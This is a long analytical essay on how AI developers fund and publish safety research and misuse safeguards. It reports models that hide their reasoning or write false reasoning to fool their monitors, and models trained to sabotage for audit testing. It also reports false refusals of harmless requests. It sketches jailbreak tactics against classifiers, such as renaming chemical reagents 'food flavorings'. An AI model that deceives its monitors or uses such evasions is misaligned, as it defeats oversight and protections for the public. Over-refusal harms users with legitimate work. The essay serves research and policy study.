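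Founders' aims are an obvious explanation for the difference in safety staffing, but customers might also explain it. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, while Musk judged Grok by how many seconds people spent talking to it. A company that sells to banks would have reasons to employ more safety staff than one that sells flirtatious AI companions, even if the same person had founded both. Microsoft is a partial counterexample, because it also sells mainly to businesses but closed its ethics team, although it kept the office that wrote the rules.

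Founders' public statements do not reliably predict safety staffing either. Musk helped found OpenAI partly because he feared what AI might do, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. By 2025, his own AI company had two or three people working to prevent catastrophic misuse.

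## What companies publish

Layoffs of safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have been too rare to show much about which safety work survives budget cuts, but the companies' published papers give some evidence. The three publish dozens of safety papers a year, and anyone can count them by topic. A count shows what researchers worked on and were allowed to write about, but not what the work cost.

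### Two counts up to early 2025

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers that these three companies published between January 2022 and July 2024 on developing advanced AI safely. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked there, and put each paper in the best-fitting category. Human feedback made up 39% of the papers, interpretability 24%, robustness 13% and safety evaluations 11%. Only one paper (1%) was about model organisms of misalignment. None was about control, meaning methods to stop a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned, for example by having a weaker but trusted model check the code it writes for hidden flaws.

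*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* is a much broader study. It starts from 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. About half of them matched a search for words such as "safety", "bias" and "robustness". A language model then screened those matches for papers on safety and reliability, and sorted the 1,178 it kept, 383 of them from companies, into eight categories. For most comparisons, the study splits credit for a paper according to where its authors worked, so if two of four authors were at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper.

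The companies increasingly wrote about alignment and testing models before release, and wrote less about bias. Only 4% of their papers addressed what the study considers high-stakes risks of products in use, such as medical and financial advice, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Six papers covered persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour, and none covered addiction.

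Companies seem to publish more about alignment than about products in use, which is the reverse of what we would expect under the hypothesis that they prefer safety work that helps them sell products.

The way the 4% was measured explains part of the puzzle. It is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI (67 out of 1,527, after dividing the credit), most of which have nothing to do with safety. Safety papers of every kind made up only 16%. The study found the 67 papers with a list of keywords that includes "clinician" and "phishing" but no term for chemical weapons or for the tricks people use to get past a model's refusals, so a paper on blocking questions about nerve agents would usually not count. The figure is therefore better evidence that companies publish little about bad medical advice than that they neglect misuse classifiers.

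Even so, the study found only four papers on moderation and filtering in the whole collection, which includes the universities' papers, and one of the four was about reviewing adverts for Google. Developers run filters on their products all day, but this work rarely leads to papers.

### Why safeguards produce few papers

Companies have to keep some safety work secret. Suppose engineers discover that their classifier misses questions about nerve agents written in a rare language. Publishing the gap before fixing it would help the people they want to stop. Delaney and colleagues thought robustness research was especially likely to go unpublished for this reason.

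Companies publish some of their defences, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a 2025 paper on its constitutional classifiers, which screen conversations for attempts to misuse the model, and a 2026 paper on how someone might plant a hidden weakness in such a classifier during training. A company can describe a method without revealing its exact settings, and a good result also advertises the product.

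Developers also publish safeguard work outside research papers. They issue system cards, which are safety reports on new models, and OpenAI regularly reports on malicious users it has stopped. *Real-World Gaps* leaves out system cards, and Delaney and colleagues counted only papers. A team might spend three months testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, publish the results in a system card, and add nothing to either total.

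*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* defines "alignment" to include making systems "functional, helpful, and harmless", so the category covers teaching a model to follow instructions, which benefits paying customers immediately. OpenAI's best-known paper on the subject had about 13,000 citations, more than all of Anthropic's papers in the collection combined. The study omitted the OpenAI paper because of a gap in its data, so the companies' influence on alignment was even greater than its figures show. Much of that influence came from work that improved products.

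The count by Delaney and colleagues has the same ambiguity. Of the 80 papers they counted, 28 were on interpretability, power-seeking, honesty, safety by design or model organisms, which are mostly long-horizon subjects. Another 31 were on human feedback, which includes both the standard training method behind today's chatbots and speculative ideas such as debate. Long-horizon research made up 35% of the total if all 31 count as product-linked, and 74% if they all count as long-horizon. The true share is somewhere in between, so these papers don't show which kind of work the companies favoured.

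Papers are also cheap compared with engineering. Suppose a developer has 10 long-horizon researchers who write eight papers a year and 60 safeguards engineers who write two. The researchers produce 80% of the papers but make up 14% of the staff. Halving the research group would save five salaries and lose four papers a year, while halving the engineering group would save 30 salaries and lose one paper. Computing costs would widen the spending gap, because a classifier runs on every customer question, while an experiment on a small model ends after a few days.

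Companies may also pay for papers because they want the attention. *Real-World Gaps* reports that OpenAI's papers on generative AI averaged 278 citations each and Anthropic's averaged 131, compared with 22 for the universities. Engineers choosing between job offers can use these citations to see where admired researchers work. A growing company therefore has a good reason to publish on interpretability, though less so if it stops hiring.

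Together, these explanations account for most of the puzzle. They also make the counts weak evidence against the hypothesis, because a company could spend several times as much on safeguards as on long-horizon research and still publish mostly long-horizon research.

### Counts from 2025 and 2026

A newer list covers both sides of the hypothesis more evenly, because it includes research that might help prevent large-scale harm from either misuse or misalignment. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the monitoring project AI Lab Watch, compiled it up to July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, extended it to the end of May 2026. The list leaves out model cards and papers on hallucinations.

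| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The institute found nothing that qualified from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. For xAI, this fits former employees' accounts of its tiny safety team.

If the companies kept up the same pace for the rest of 2026, the top three would publish a total of 48 papers, up from 38 in 2025 and 22 in 2023. Anthropic would publish about 19, one fewer than the year before, although its quarterly revenue more than tripled between the start of the year and the autumn. Differences of one or two papers mean little because the people choosing which papers to include changed halfway through 2025.

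OpenAI's row shows that publication counts can lag behind changes inside a company. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team and lost many of its best-known safety researchers, yet it published 12 papers that year, more than in any other year in the table. Some of them were probably finished or nearly finished before the team closed. After budget cuts, a company's count might likewise hold steady for a year.

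The number of safety publications a company produces can rise while their share of its output falls. If a company published 20 posts one year, 10 of them on safety, and 60 the next, 20 of them on safety, its safety output would double while the share fell from a half to a third. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify the titles of 86 Anthropic blog posts, 59 OpenAI posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. Safety's share was falling at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at Google DeepMind. The analysis suggests that Anthropic's share may have fallen in a similar way to the example, because the people behind products such as Claude Code, its programming tool, had more to announce. The analysis also counts a short blog post the same as a major paper.

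### The growth in model organisms

Delaney and colleagues expected companies in general to keep neglecting model organisms of misalignment, but thought Anthropic might continue the work. By 2026 Anthropic was doing much more of it. Its alignment blog lists 11 entries for 2024, 37 for 2025 and 19 for the first seven months of 2026, including a few announcements. Four of the 2025 entries describe model organisms by that name, and several others involve similar models. In January 2026 Anthropic reported training models to sabotage the company so that it could test whether its audits would catch them before release. Two months later it released 56 models with hidden behaviours planted in them for other researchers to practise finding.

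Control also became an active field, as Delaney and colleagues had predicted. In late 2025, Anthropic published a toolkit for testing control methods, and in May 2026 it published a collection of misbehaviour that monitoring systems tend to miss.

The number of blog entries probably exaggerates the growth, because the blog accepts early findings that would not justify a full paper. OpenAI later started a similar blog and said in its first post, *Hello World*, that it wanted to share work that would otherwise have stayed unpublished. In *Announcing*, a post about the launch, a member of OpenAI's alignment team recalled finding more safety research at the company than expected, much of it too short or informal for the main blog. If researchers post 10 notes that they would once have left in a shared folder, the count rises by 10 without any change in the budget.

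Growth in work on model organisms is harder to see outside Anthropic. No count breaks down each company's papers by topic after March 2025, so it is unclear whether Google DeepMind or OpenAI did much more of this work than before. OpenAI did publish its experiments on reducing scheming in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for misalignment that year.

A simple commercial theory still doesn't explain Anthropic's record, because the company expanded the research with the weakest business case. It may have done so because its founders and staff cared about the work, which would give the research some protection from budget cuts. Or it may have had enough money to pay for almost anything its researchers proposed, in which case the work would be easy to cut. Or models may have begun to misbehave in ways that mattered to customers, making the research useful sooner than Delaney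 and colleagues expected.

Some of the work may also depend on temporary researchers. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic pays fellows to work for four months on safety questions, including model organisms, interpretability and model welfare, with its staff as mentors. Like OpenAI's fellowship, this programme would be easy to cancel, and new papers from it would stop appearing some months later.

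### Tighter rules on publishing

Google DeepMind is the clearest case of a company restricting what its researchers publish. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had made papers harder to release to protect its lead over competitors. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the story relied on seven current and former scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Fortune (2026) adds that some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI had to wait six months.

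Some of the papers held back may have mattered for safety. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, the company blocked work that showed Google's models performing worse than others or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* also mentions safety researchers at Google DeepMind, known to its author, who said it had become harder to get resources or permission to publish. That account is second-hand and doesn't show how many people had this trouble, but it is one of the few to mention resources as well as permission.

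The company published 13 safety papers in 2023 and 9 in 2025, then published at a faster rate in early 2026. The new rules may have caused some of the decline, but the decline had begun by 2024. *Real-World Gaps* found that Google DeepMind published far fewer papers of all kinds on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, when it was also taking over more of the work on Gemini. Several universities, which had no product secrets to protect, also published less that year, so something other than secrecy may explain part of the drop.

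Other evidence suggests that companies were becoming more secretive in general. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers became less open about their main models in 2025, after becoming more open the year before. In November 2026, Wilkins reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that Google DeepMind employees in London were increasingly frustrated by legally binding limits on what they could say.

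Restricting what its researchers can publish may have made it harder for Google DeepMind to keep them. Fortune reports that the company's balance of hires and departures worsened at about the same time as it tightened its publication rules, according to the research firm Zeki, and that a quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic. Zeki's researchers thought the rules might have removed one of the company's main attractions. Competitors were also offering enormous salaries, so the timing only suggests a link. If Zeki is right, a company short of money would have a reason to keep letting researchers publish, because doing so costs much less than raising their pay.

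A budget squeeze could also lead a company to publish less, because a company that fears losing customers has more reason to hide useful results from competitors. If Google DeepMind published half as many safety papers during a crash, outsiders could track the researchers named on earlier papers to help determine whether Alphabet had dismissed them or stopped them from publishing. Dismissed researchers would soon start publishing from universities or other companies.

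## What companies tell investors, staff and the public

Executives talk about safety much more often than they publish figures on it. Their statements might help predict which teams they would protect from cuts, but promises are easy to make while money is plentiful. The weight a statement deserves depends partly on what the company would lose if it proved false.

### The price of a false statement

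False statements cost companies most in securities filings. Before selling shares to the US public, a company files a registration statement that includes a prospectus describing its business and risks. If the prospectus contains an important falsehood, or misleads by leaving something out, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public. If a falsehood in its prospectus came to light and the shares fell 10% below their issue price, buyers might claim about $8 billion.

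A company that breaks or rewrites its own safety policy may lose the trust of staff and regulators, but it usually owes nobody money. Interviews and social media posts carry even less risk. Investors can sue a listed company over what its executives tell journalists, but they generally have to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was, and most remarks about safety are too vague for investors to prove this.

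This ranking works better for promises than for warnings. Investors sue companies for hiding risks, but hardly ever for describing risks that never materialize, so lawyers list every risk they can think of. If Anthropic promised in its prospectus to spend at least $1 billion a year on alignment research, that would be strong evidence, because breaking the promise would invite a lawsuit. A company risks little by warning that safety work might reduce profits, even if it never intends to give up any profit.

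### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI without appropriate safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also admitted that its safeguards against misuse "are incomplete" and that people had already got around them.

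Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on having the best models. It warned that the models' abilities may therefore "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Investors might worry more that safety measures would hold back sales. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised them to watch whether stronger safeguards could delay releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models.

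Anthropic was already adjusting product safeguards to suit its customers when it was far from short of money. It had at first required business customers to let it store their data so that it could monitor how they used its newest models. Mowshowitz lists problems with data retention among the reasons Anthropic had a difficult third quarter. Revenue still grew by 45% that quarter. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the company had introduced a way to monitor use without storing the data, and was trying to relax some other safeguards because customers complained about refusals. The new monitoring doesn't reduce safety if it works as well as the old, but relaxing a filter might let through some of the requests it was meant to stop.

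Mowshowitz thought Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. In his view, the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to "pay real costs for safety". For example, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, and writes that concerns "have been raised" instead of stating its own view.

An obvious objection is that lawyers write risk factors, and they would be just as cautious for a company devoted to safety as for any other. Mowshowitz agrees that most of any such filing is boilerplate. Shareholders could also quote a sentence about giving up revenue in a lawsuit after a bad year. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, reports that Anthropic even warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

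If the reply is right, the cautious wording is only weak evidence that Anthropic is unwilling to pay for safety. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of unwilling companies would file a prospectus like this one, and 90% of willing companies would too. Someone who began by thinking there was a 50% chance that Anthropic was unwilling should then raise that to only about 51%.

Mowshowitz's criticism is also less damaging to safety research than it first appears, because it implies that Anthropic has the willingness it is accused of playing down. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) had credited the company with sometimes doing admirable things "at substantial cost". If both points are right, Anthropic would protect more research in a crisis than its prospectus suggests. But it would then have to explain the spending to shareholders who had expected a more ordinary company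 when they invested.

### Safety research done by models

Another passage, quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), may matter more for safety researchers' jobs. In it, Anthropic tells investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". The company warns that misaligned models could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in future models. Its models have also become better at hiding their aims, so Anthropic may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

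Models that can do safety research give a company a new way to save money on it. Suppose Anthropic employed 100 alignment researchers at $1m a year each, and its models could do half of their work for $20m of compute a year. Anthropic could dismiss 50 people, save $30m a year and truthfully tell investors that it was doing as much alignment research as before. Its research on scheming would then depend more on models that might be scheming themselves.

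This complicates the idea that safeguard work would be easier to automate than long-horizon research. If models can already do part of the research, both kinds of staff may lose their jobs, and headcounts will become a worse guide to how much research a company does.

Relying on models also gives Anthropic a commercial reason to study scheming. According to Mowshowitz, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. If that is right, Anthropic itself would be the first to need a reliable test of scheming. If it asks Claude to check the training code for the next Claude, it needs to know before the training run starts whether Claude would hide a flaw.

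This reason supports only some long-horizon research. A manager could use it to defend a project that catches sabotage in code this year, but would find it much harder to use for research on whether models have interests that matter morally.

### Who could stop a cut

News reports on Anthropic's prospectus mention no safety budget and no promise to maintain one, and such a promise would probably have been reported. Anthropic does describe who could make or prevent a cut. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company says that as a public benefit corporation it must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

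Balancing does not require any particular amount of spending. Directors with $100m left could justify spending it on interpretability by citing the company's purpose, or spending it on staying solvent by arguing that a bankrupt company can't develop AI responsibly. Chakravorti points out that Delaware law requires such companies to report regularly on how they have served the people they affect, but that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results. A company could make its research team much smaller and still file such reports.

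Voting rights give stronger protection, at least against outside shareholders. The co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company.

The trust could in theory also restrain the founders. *The Filing*, from thesythesis.ai, describes a trust of up to five trustees, who can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. But Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Even determined trustees would find it awkward to replace directors over one research team's budget, so the team's survival would mostly depend on what the founders wanted.

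However, the founders' votes cannot release Anthropic from its contracts with suppliers. Mills reports that some of the company's computing agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, while its customers can reduce their usage fairly quickly. Missing certain payments could put the company in default on other agreements too, force it to repay debts early and perhaps cut off its access to chips.

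In another invented example, a developer expects $60 billion in revenue and has promised $40 billion to computing suppliers, which leaves $20 billion for everything else, including the salaries of safety and sales staff. If revenue falls by a sixth, to $50 billion, the developer still owes the $40 billion, so the remainder halves to $10 billion. A company with large savings, such as Anthropic, could cover the gap for a while. Without savings, a moderate fall in revenue could force deep cuts in whatever the company had not signed a contract to buy.

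These contracts are the best evidence in the prospectus of what the company would pay for first. Anthropic also warned that if it overestimated demand, it could end up paying for computing capacity it barely used, which would leave idle chips for researchers.

### Revisions to safety policies

Anthropic has also made safety commitments outside its securities filings. The best known was its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which set out the safeguards the company would need as its models became more dangerous. The policy required the company to stop if those safeguards weren't ready.

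According to the newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the original policy implied this pause but never explicitly promised it. The policy also let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them. But a longtime critic recalled employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", as Ulysses' crew bound him so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

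In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some of the numerical thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy with less exact descriptions. In response, SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, lowered the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9. In February 2026 Anthropic revised the policy again, replacing the commitment to pause with what thesythesis.ai describes as nonbinding roadmaps.

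Critics have noticed that Anthropic was worth more each time it changed the policy. techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* follows the binding commitment from when the company was valued at $4 billion, through $183 billion in September 2025, to the commitment's removal at $380 billion. The post does not claim that one caused the other, and the dates cannot show this. Anthropic's valuation rose so steadily that it would have been higher at almost any later date, whether the company loosened or tightened the policy. Its models and its competitors were also becoming more capable over the same period.

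The revisions show that Anthropic could give up a prominent commitment even when it wasn't short of money. The escape clause suggests that competition had more to do with the decision than a lack of money did. Anthropic takes a similar position on Amodei's more recent proposal to slow development of the strongest models. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but will adopt the rest of the proposal only if the whole industry does.

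A developer would be most likely to drop commitments like these if it ran short of money while its rivals did not. In a crash that hit everyone, its rivals might slow down too, and the commitments would be easier to keep. This matches the 2008 data, in which companies protected development more when competitors still had money.

These policies don't set budgets, though. Anthropic could hire more alignment researchers on the same day it removed the promise to pause, and it kept publishing on its alignment blog after February 2026. OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute to the Superalignment team was much closer to a budget, but outsiders couldn't check whether the company was keeping that promise. A useful commitment would need regular figures that an auditor could verify.

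### Interviews and posts

Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. In September 2026 the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a critic of Anthropic, described the answer in a post, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). Soares wrote that Amodei changed the subject and came closest to answering when he said that the "chance that things go wrong" was "not all that high".

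Someone could believe both statements, since a 10% chance is "not all that high" for rain but very high for a plane crash. Still, the two would lead a listener to expect quite different budgets, and Amodei faced no obvious consequences for making both, so neither is a good basis for a forecast.

Some other public remarks from the industry were more alarmed. In September Anthropic's head of alignment wrote on X that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe". Sam Altman, also on X, recommended a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. The head of alignment knows the research well, and publicly doubting one's employer carries some risk, so that remark deserves more weight than a general expression of concern, though it might also help the alignment team get a bigger budget. Altman's endorsement put little burden on OpenAI unless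 its competitors agreed to the limits.

### Staff who doubt that the strongest models are safe

Employees have less reason than executives to reassure investors. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. In internal tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a false version to satisfy the people monitoring them.

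Staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted their companies to stop training new models. Another idea was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell products built on them. Several employees said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, or no longer appreciated how serious the risks were.

These people took a risk by talking, since OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers weeks earlier for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, so they were less likely to be exaggerating for fun. But they were anonymous, and worried people are more likely than others to talk to a reporter. "Many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them.

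OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". This is a plainer statement about making sacrifices than anything reported from its prospectus, but a false statement would have more serious consequences in a prospectus. It is also hard to prove false, because saying it "may" slow down doesn't commit the company to doing so. Anthropic's example was more convincing because the company had already made the sacrifice, though at a time when it could easily do so. It said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

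If the staff are right, they may have found the strongest commercial argument for long-horizon research. A company earns less from a model it can't safely release, so research that makes release possible would pay off much sooner. In the earlier example, the $10m research project on scheming was worth only $5.4m at a discount rate of 30%, because its return took five years. If the same return came after two years, the project would be worth $11.8m, and even a company using that rate would fund it.

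A company's spending on safety depends on what its executives believe. If they think a few more filters will make the model safe enough, they will pay for filters. If they decide to keep the model internal and earn money from what it produces, they may feel less urgency about making it safe for the public, although they would still need it not to sabotage their work. If they agree with the staff who want to stop training, the company will save a great deal on compute but may lose the investors who fund its research.

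### What leaders would say about a squeeze

A chief executive who said which safety team would be cut first would give better evidence than any of these statements, but chief executives have good reasons not to say. The team's best researchers would start looking for other jobs, and critics would quote the remark for years. Neither company's answer to Mills ranks one kind of safety work above another. Altman and Greg Brockman came closer in a 2024 statement that favoured testing models under development, but they were describing how to do safety work well, not what to cut.

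*The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its pledges. Some signatories run or helped found other AI companies, so they may benefit if Anthropic loses customers. But if the accusation is true, Anthropic has a reason to keep some research, because closing a famous interpretability team would damage the brand it relies on to raise money and hire.

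A company's reputation for safety gives it a reason to protect the research that outsiders can see. If Anthropic had 60 interpretability researchers, it could keep the 15 whose papers attract attention and cut the rest, and most outsiders would still think of it as the company that studies the insides of its models. But the other 45 might be doing the slower work that those papers depend on. Cuts to safeguards can also be hard to see, because a customer notices when a filter blocks a harmless question but can't tell how many people keep the filter up to date.

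## What misuse safeguards cost and whom they protect

At the start of 2025, a strong misuse classifier added nearly a quarter to the cost of running a model. A year later, Anthropic had cut the added cost to about 1%. By the summer of 2026, people were complaining about the burdens on customers, such as refusals of harmless requests and new rules about storing their data.

### How a classifier works

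Anthropic's classifiers are based on written rules, which the company calls a constitution. For chemistry, the rules allow the model to explain a high-school lesson but not to help someone purify restricted chemicals. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write examples of allowed and forbidden conversations. They translated and reworded the examples, disguised some as known attacks, and trained smaller models to tell the harmful ones from the harmless.

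In the 2025 system, one classifier checks the user's message before the main model replies. Another checks the reply as the model writes it and, after every word or so, estimates how likely the whole reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply mid-sentence. Lowering the threshold catches more weapons advice but also interrupts more harmless answers, such as help with pharmacology homework.

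After an alarm, the system may refuse the request or hand it to a weaker model that knows less about the dangerous subject. Other checks run later, on stored conversations. Twenty accounts could each ask one innocent-looking question about nerve agents and look suspicious only when someone reads the questions together. Staff can read the flagged conversations and ban the accounts.

### The falling cost of computing

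Sharma and colleagues first built a strict prototype and invited 405 people to attack it, offering up to $15,000. The attackers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that makes a model answer nearly any forbidden question in a field. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten test questions answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

The prototype also refused too many harmless requests, so the researchers built a more practical version. It stopped over 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the share of requests refused. In Anthropic's sample of 5,000 conversations, that is about 19 extra refusals, too few to rule out chance. The best-known results therefore come from two systems, since people attacked the prototype and the costs were measured on the practical version.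 According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a participant in one of its bug bounty programmes eventually found a universal jailbreak.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could exploit the old system because it read questions and answers separately. For example, attackers told the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so the answer looked harmless by itself. A single classifier that read both together was harder to fool, but it needed 50% more compute.

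The researchers recovered that compute, and much more, by checking most conversations only lightly. In the final version, a probe screens all traffic by reading activity the main model already produces, so it needs little extra compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. If the probe raises a false alarm over a student's question, the larger classifier can still let the answer through. Running the larger classifier on only 5.5% of traffic cuts its compute use about eighteenfold, and a more efficient classifier reduced compute further.

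Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

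The saving in computing is large enough to be convincing. The safety improvement is less certain, because the last row is based on a single serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. If the final design had been no safer than the oldest one, testers would have found 3.7 such weaknesses on average, but they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third design, though this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

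Most of the drop in refusal rate that Anthropic advertised, from 0.38% to 0.05%, seems to have come from something other than the new design. The older design in this comparison already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

Suppose a developer spends $1bn a year on running its models. A safeguard that adds 20% to the bill costs $200m a year, and one that adds 1% costs $10m. The chemical weapons classifier in the earlier example cost $10m and was worth funding because it brought in $6m and removed an 8% chance of a $100m fine. If it had cost $200m, even removing a 100% chance of the fine would not have justified it. A safeguard that adds less to the computing bill can therefore keep its funding with much weaker incentives.

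The 1% figure is for guarding Claude Opus 4, a large, expensive model. The same classifier would add about 5% to the cost of running a model that was a fifth as expensive. Safeguards are therefore harder to justify on the cheap models that developers offer to large numbers of consumers.

Staff may cost more than the computing, because someone has to keep the classifier up to date. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5. If a developer employed 100 people on this work at $1m each, they would cost ten times the $10m of computing.

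### One model with two levels of protection

Developers advertise their progress on safeguards that protect the buyer, such as those against leaked files, hidden instructions and invented facts. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* mentions the company's best result so far on an outside test of resistance to hidden instructions. Classifiers for biology and hacking mostly protect people other than the buyer, but the buyer gets the false refusals.

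Anthropic's two top products, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against biological misuse and hacking, and anyone can buy it. Mythos has looser ones, and organisations have to apply for it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the same price for both. Some security firms and biologists are therefore willing to go through vetting to get fewer safeguards, although the scheme for biologists leaves all the unrelated protections in place.

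The difference affects ordinary work too. On a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. For the 5.2 versions, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a gap of less than one percentage point on a test of scientific research. Because the tests differ, the smaller gap doesn't show that users now lose less performance.

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its safeguards interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and sent the blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% above because a session can contain many requests, the safeguards covered more subjects, and some of the interruptions were correct. Even so, a programmer who works with the model all day might well notice the interruptions.

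Anthropic had chosen to accept these false alarms. It set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and made this "safety margin" larger than in any earlier launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company blocked almost all biology questions at first. The alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while Anthropic built a more precise classifier.

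This gives safeguards that protect outsiders a commercial value that the chemical weapons example left out. A bank may not care whether its assistant would help a terrorist, but it can't buy an assistant that the developer thinks is too dangerous to release. The developer therefore has a reason to keep whatever protection it needs for a launch, but less reason to pay for more.

Governments can also raise the amount of protection needed. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls because Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not quickly check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It argued that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged harmless requests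 from people writing and fixing code more often.

Customers, however, pushed against the safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, as saying his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. Perla's company benefits when customers use several models, so this is weak evidence on its own. But losing a few customers could easily cost a developer more than running the safeguards. If the developer with the $1bn serving bill had $2bn in revenue, losing 1% of it to false refusals would cost $20m, twice what the classifier costs to run.

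Anthropic responded quickly. It reported about 85% fewer interruptions over biology in August and, with Fable 5.1 in September, about 60% fewer over hacking in its programming tool. It acknowledged that Fable's hacking safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

### Who keeps the conversations

Checks on stored conversations caused a separate dispute. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic kept business conversations with Fable and Mythos for 30 days, even for organisations that had arranged for it to store nothing. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many sessions and accounts, so analysing each conversation and then deleting it isn't enough. But banks and law firms often have strict rules about who may see their data, and many found the policy hard to accept.

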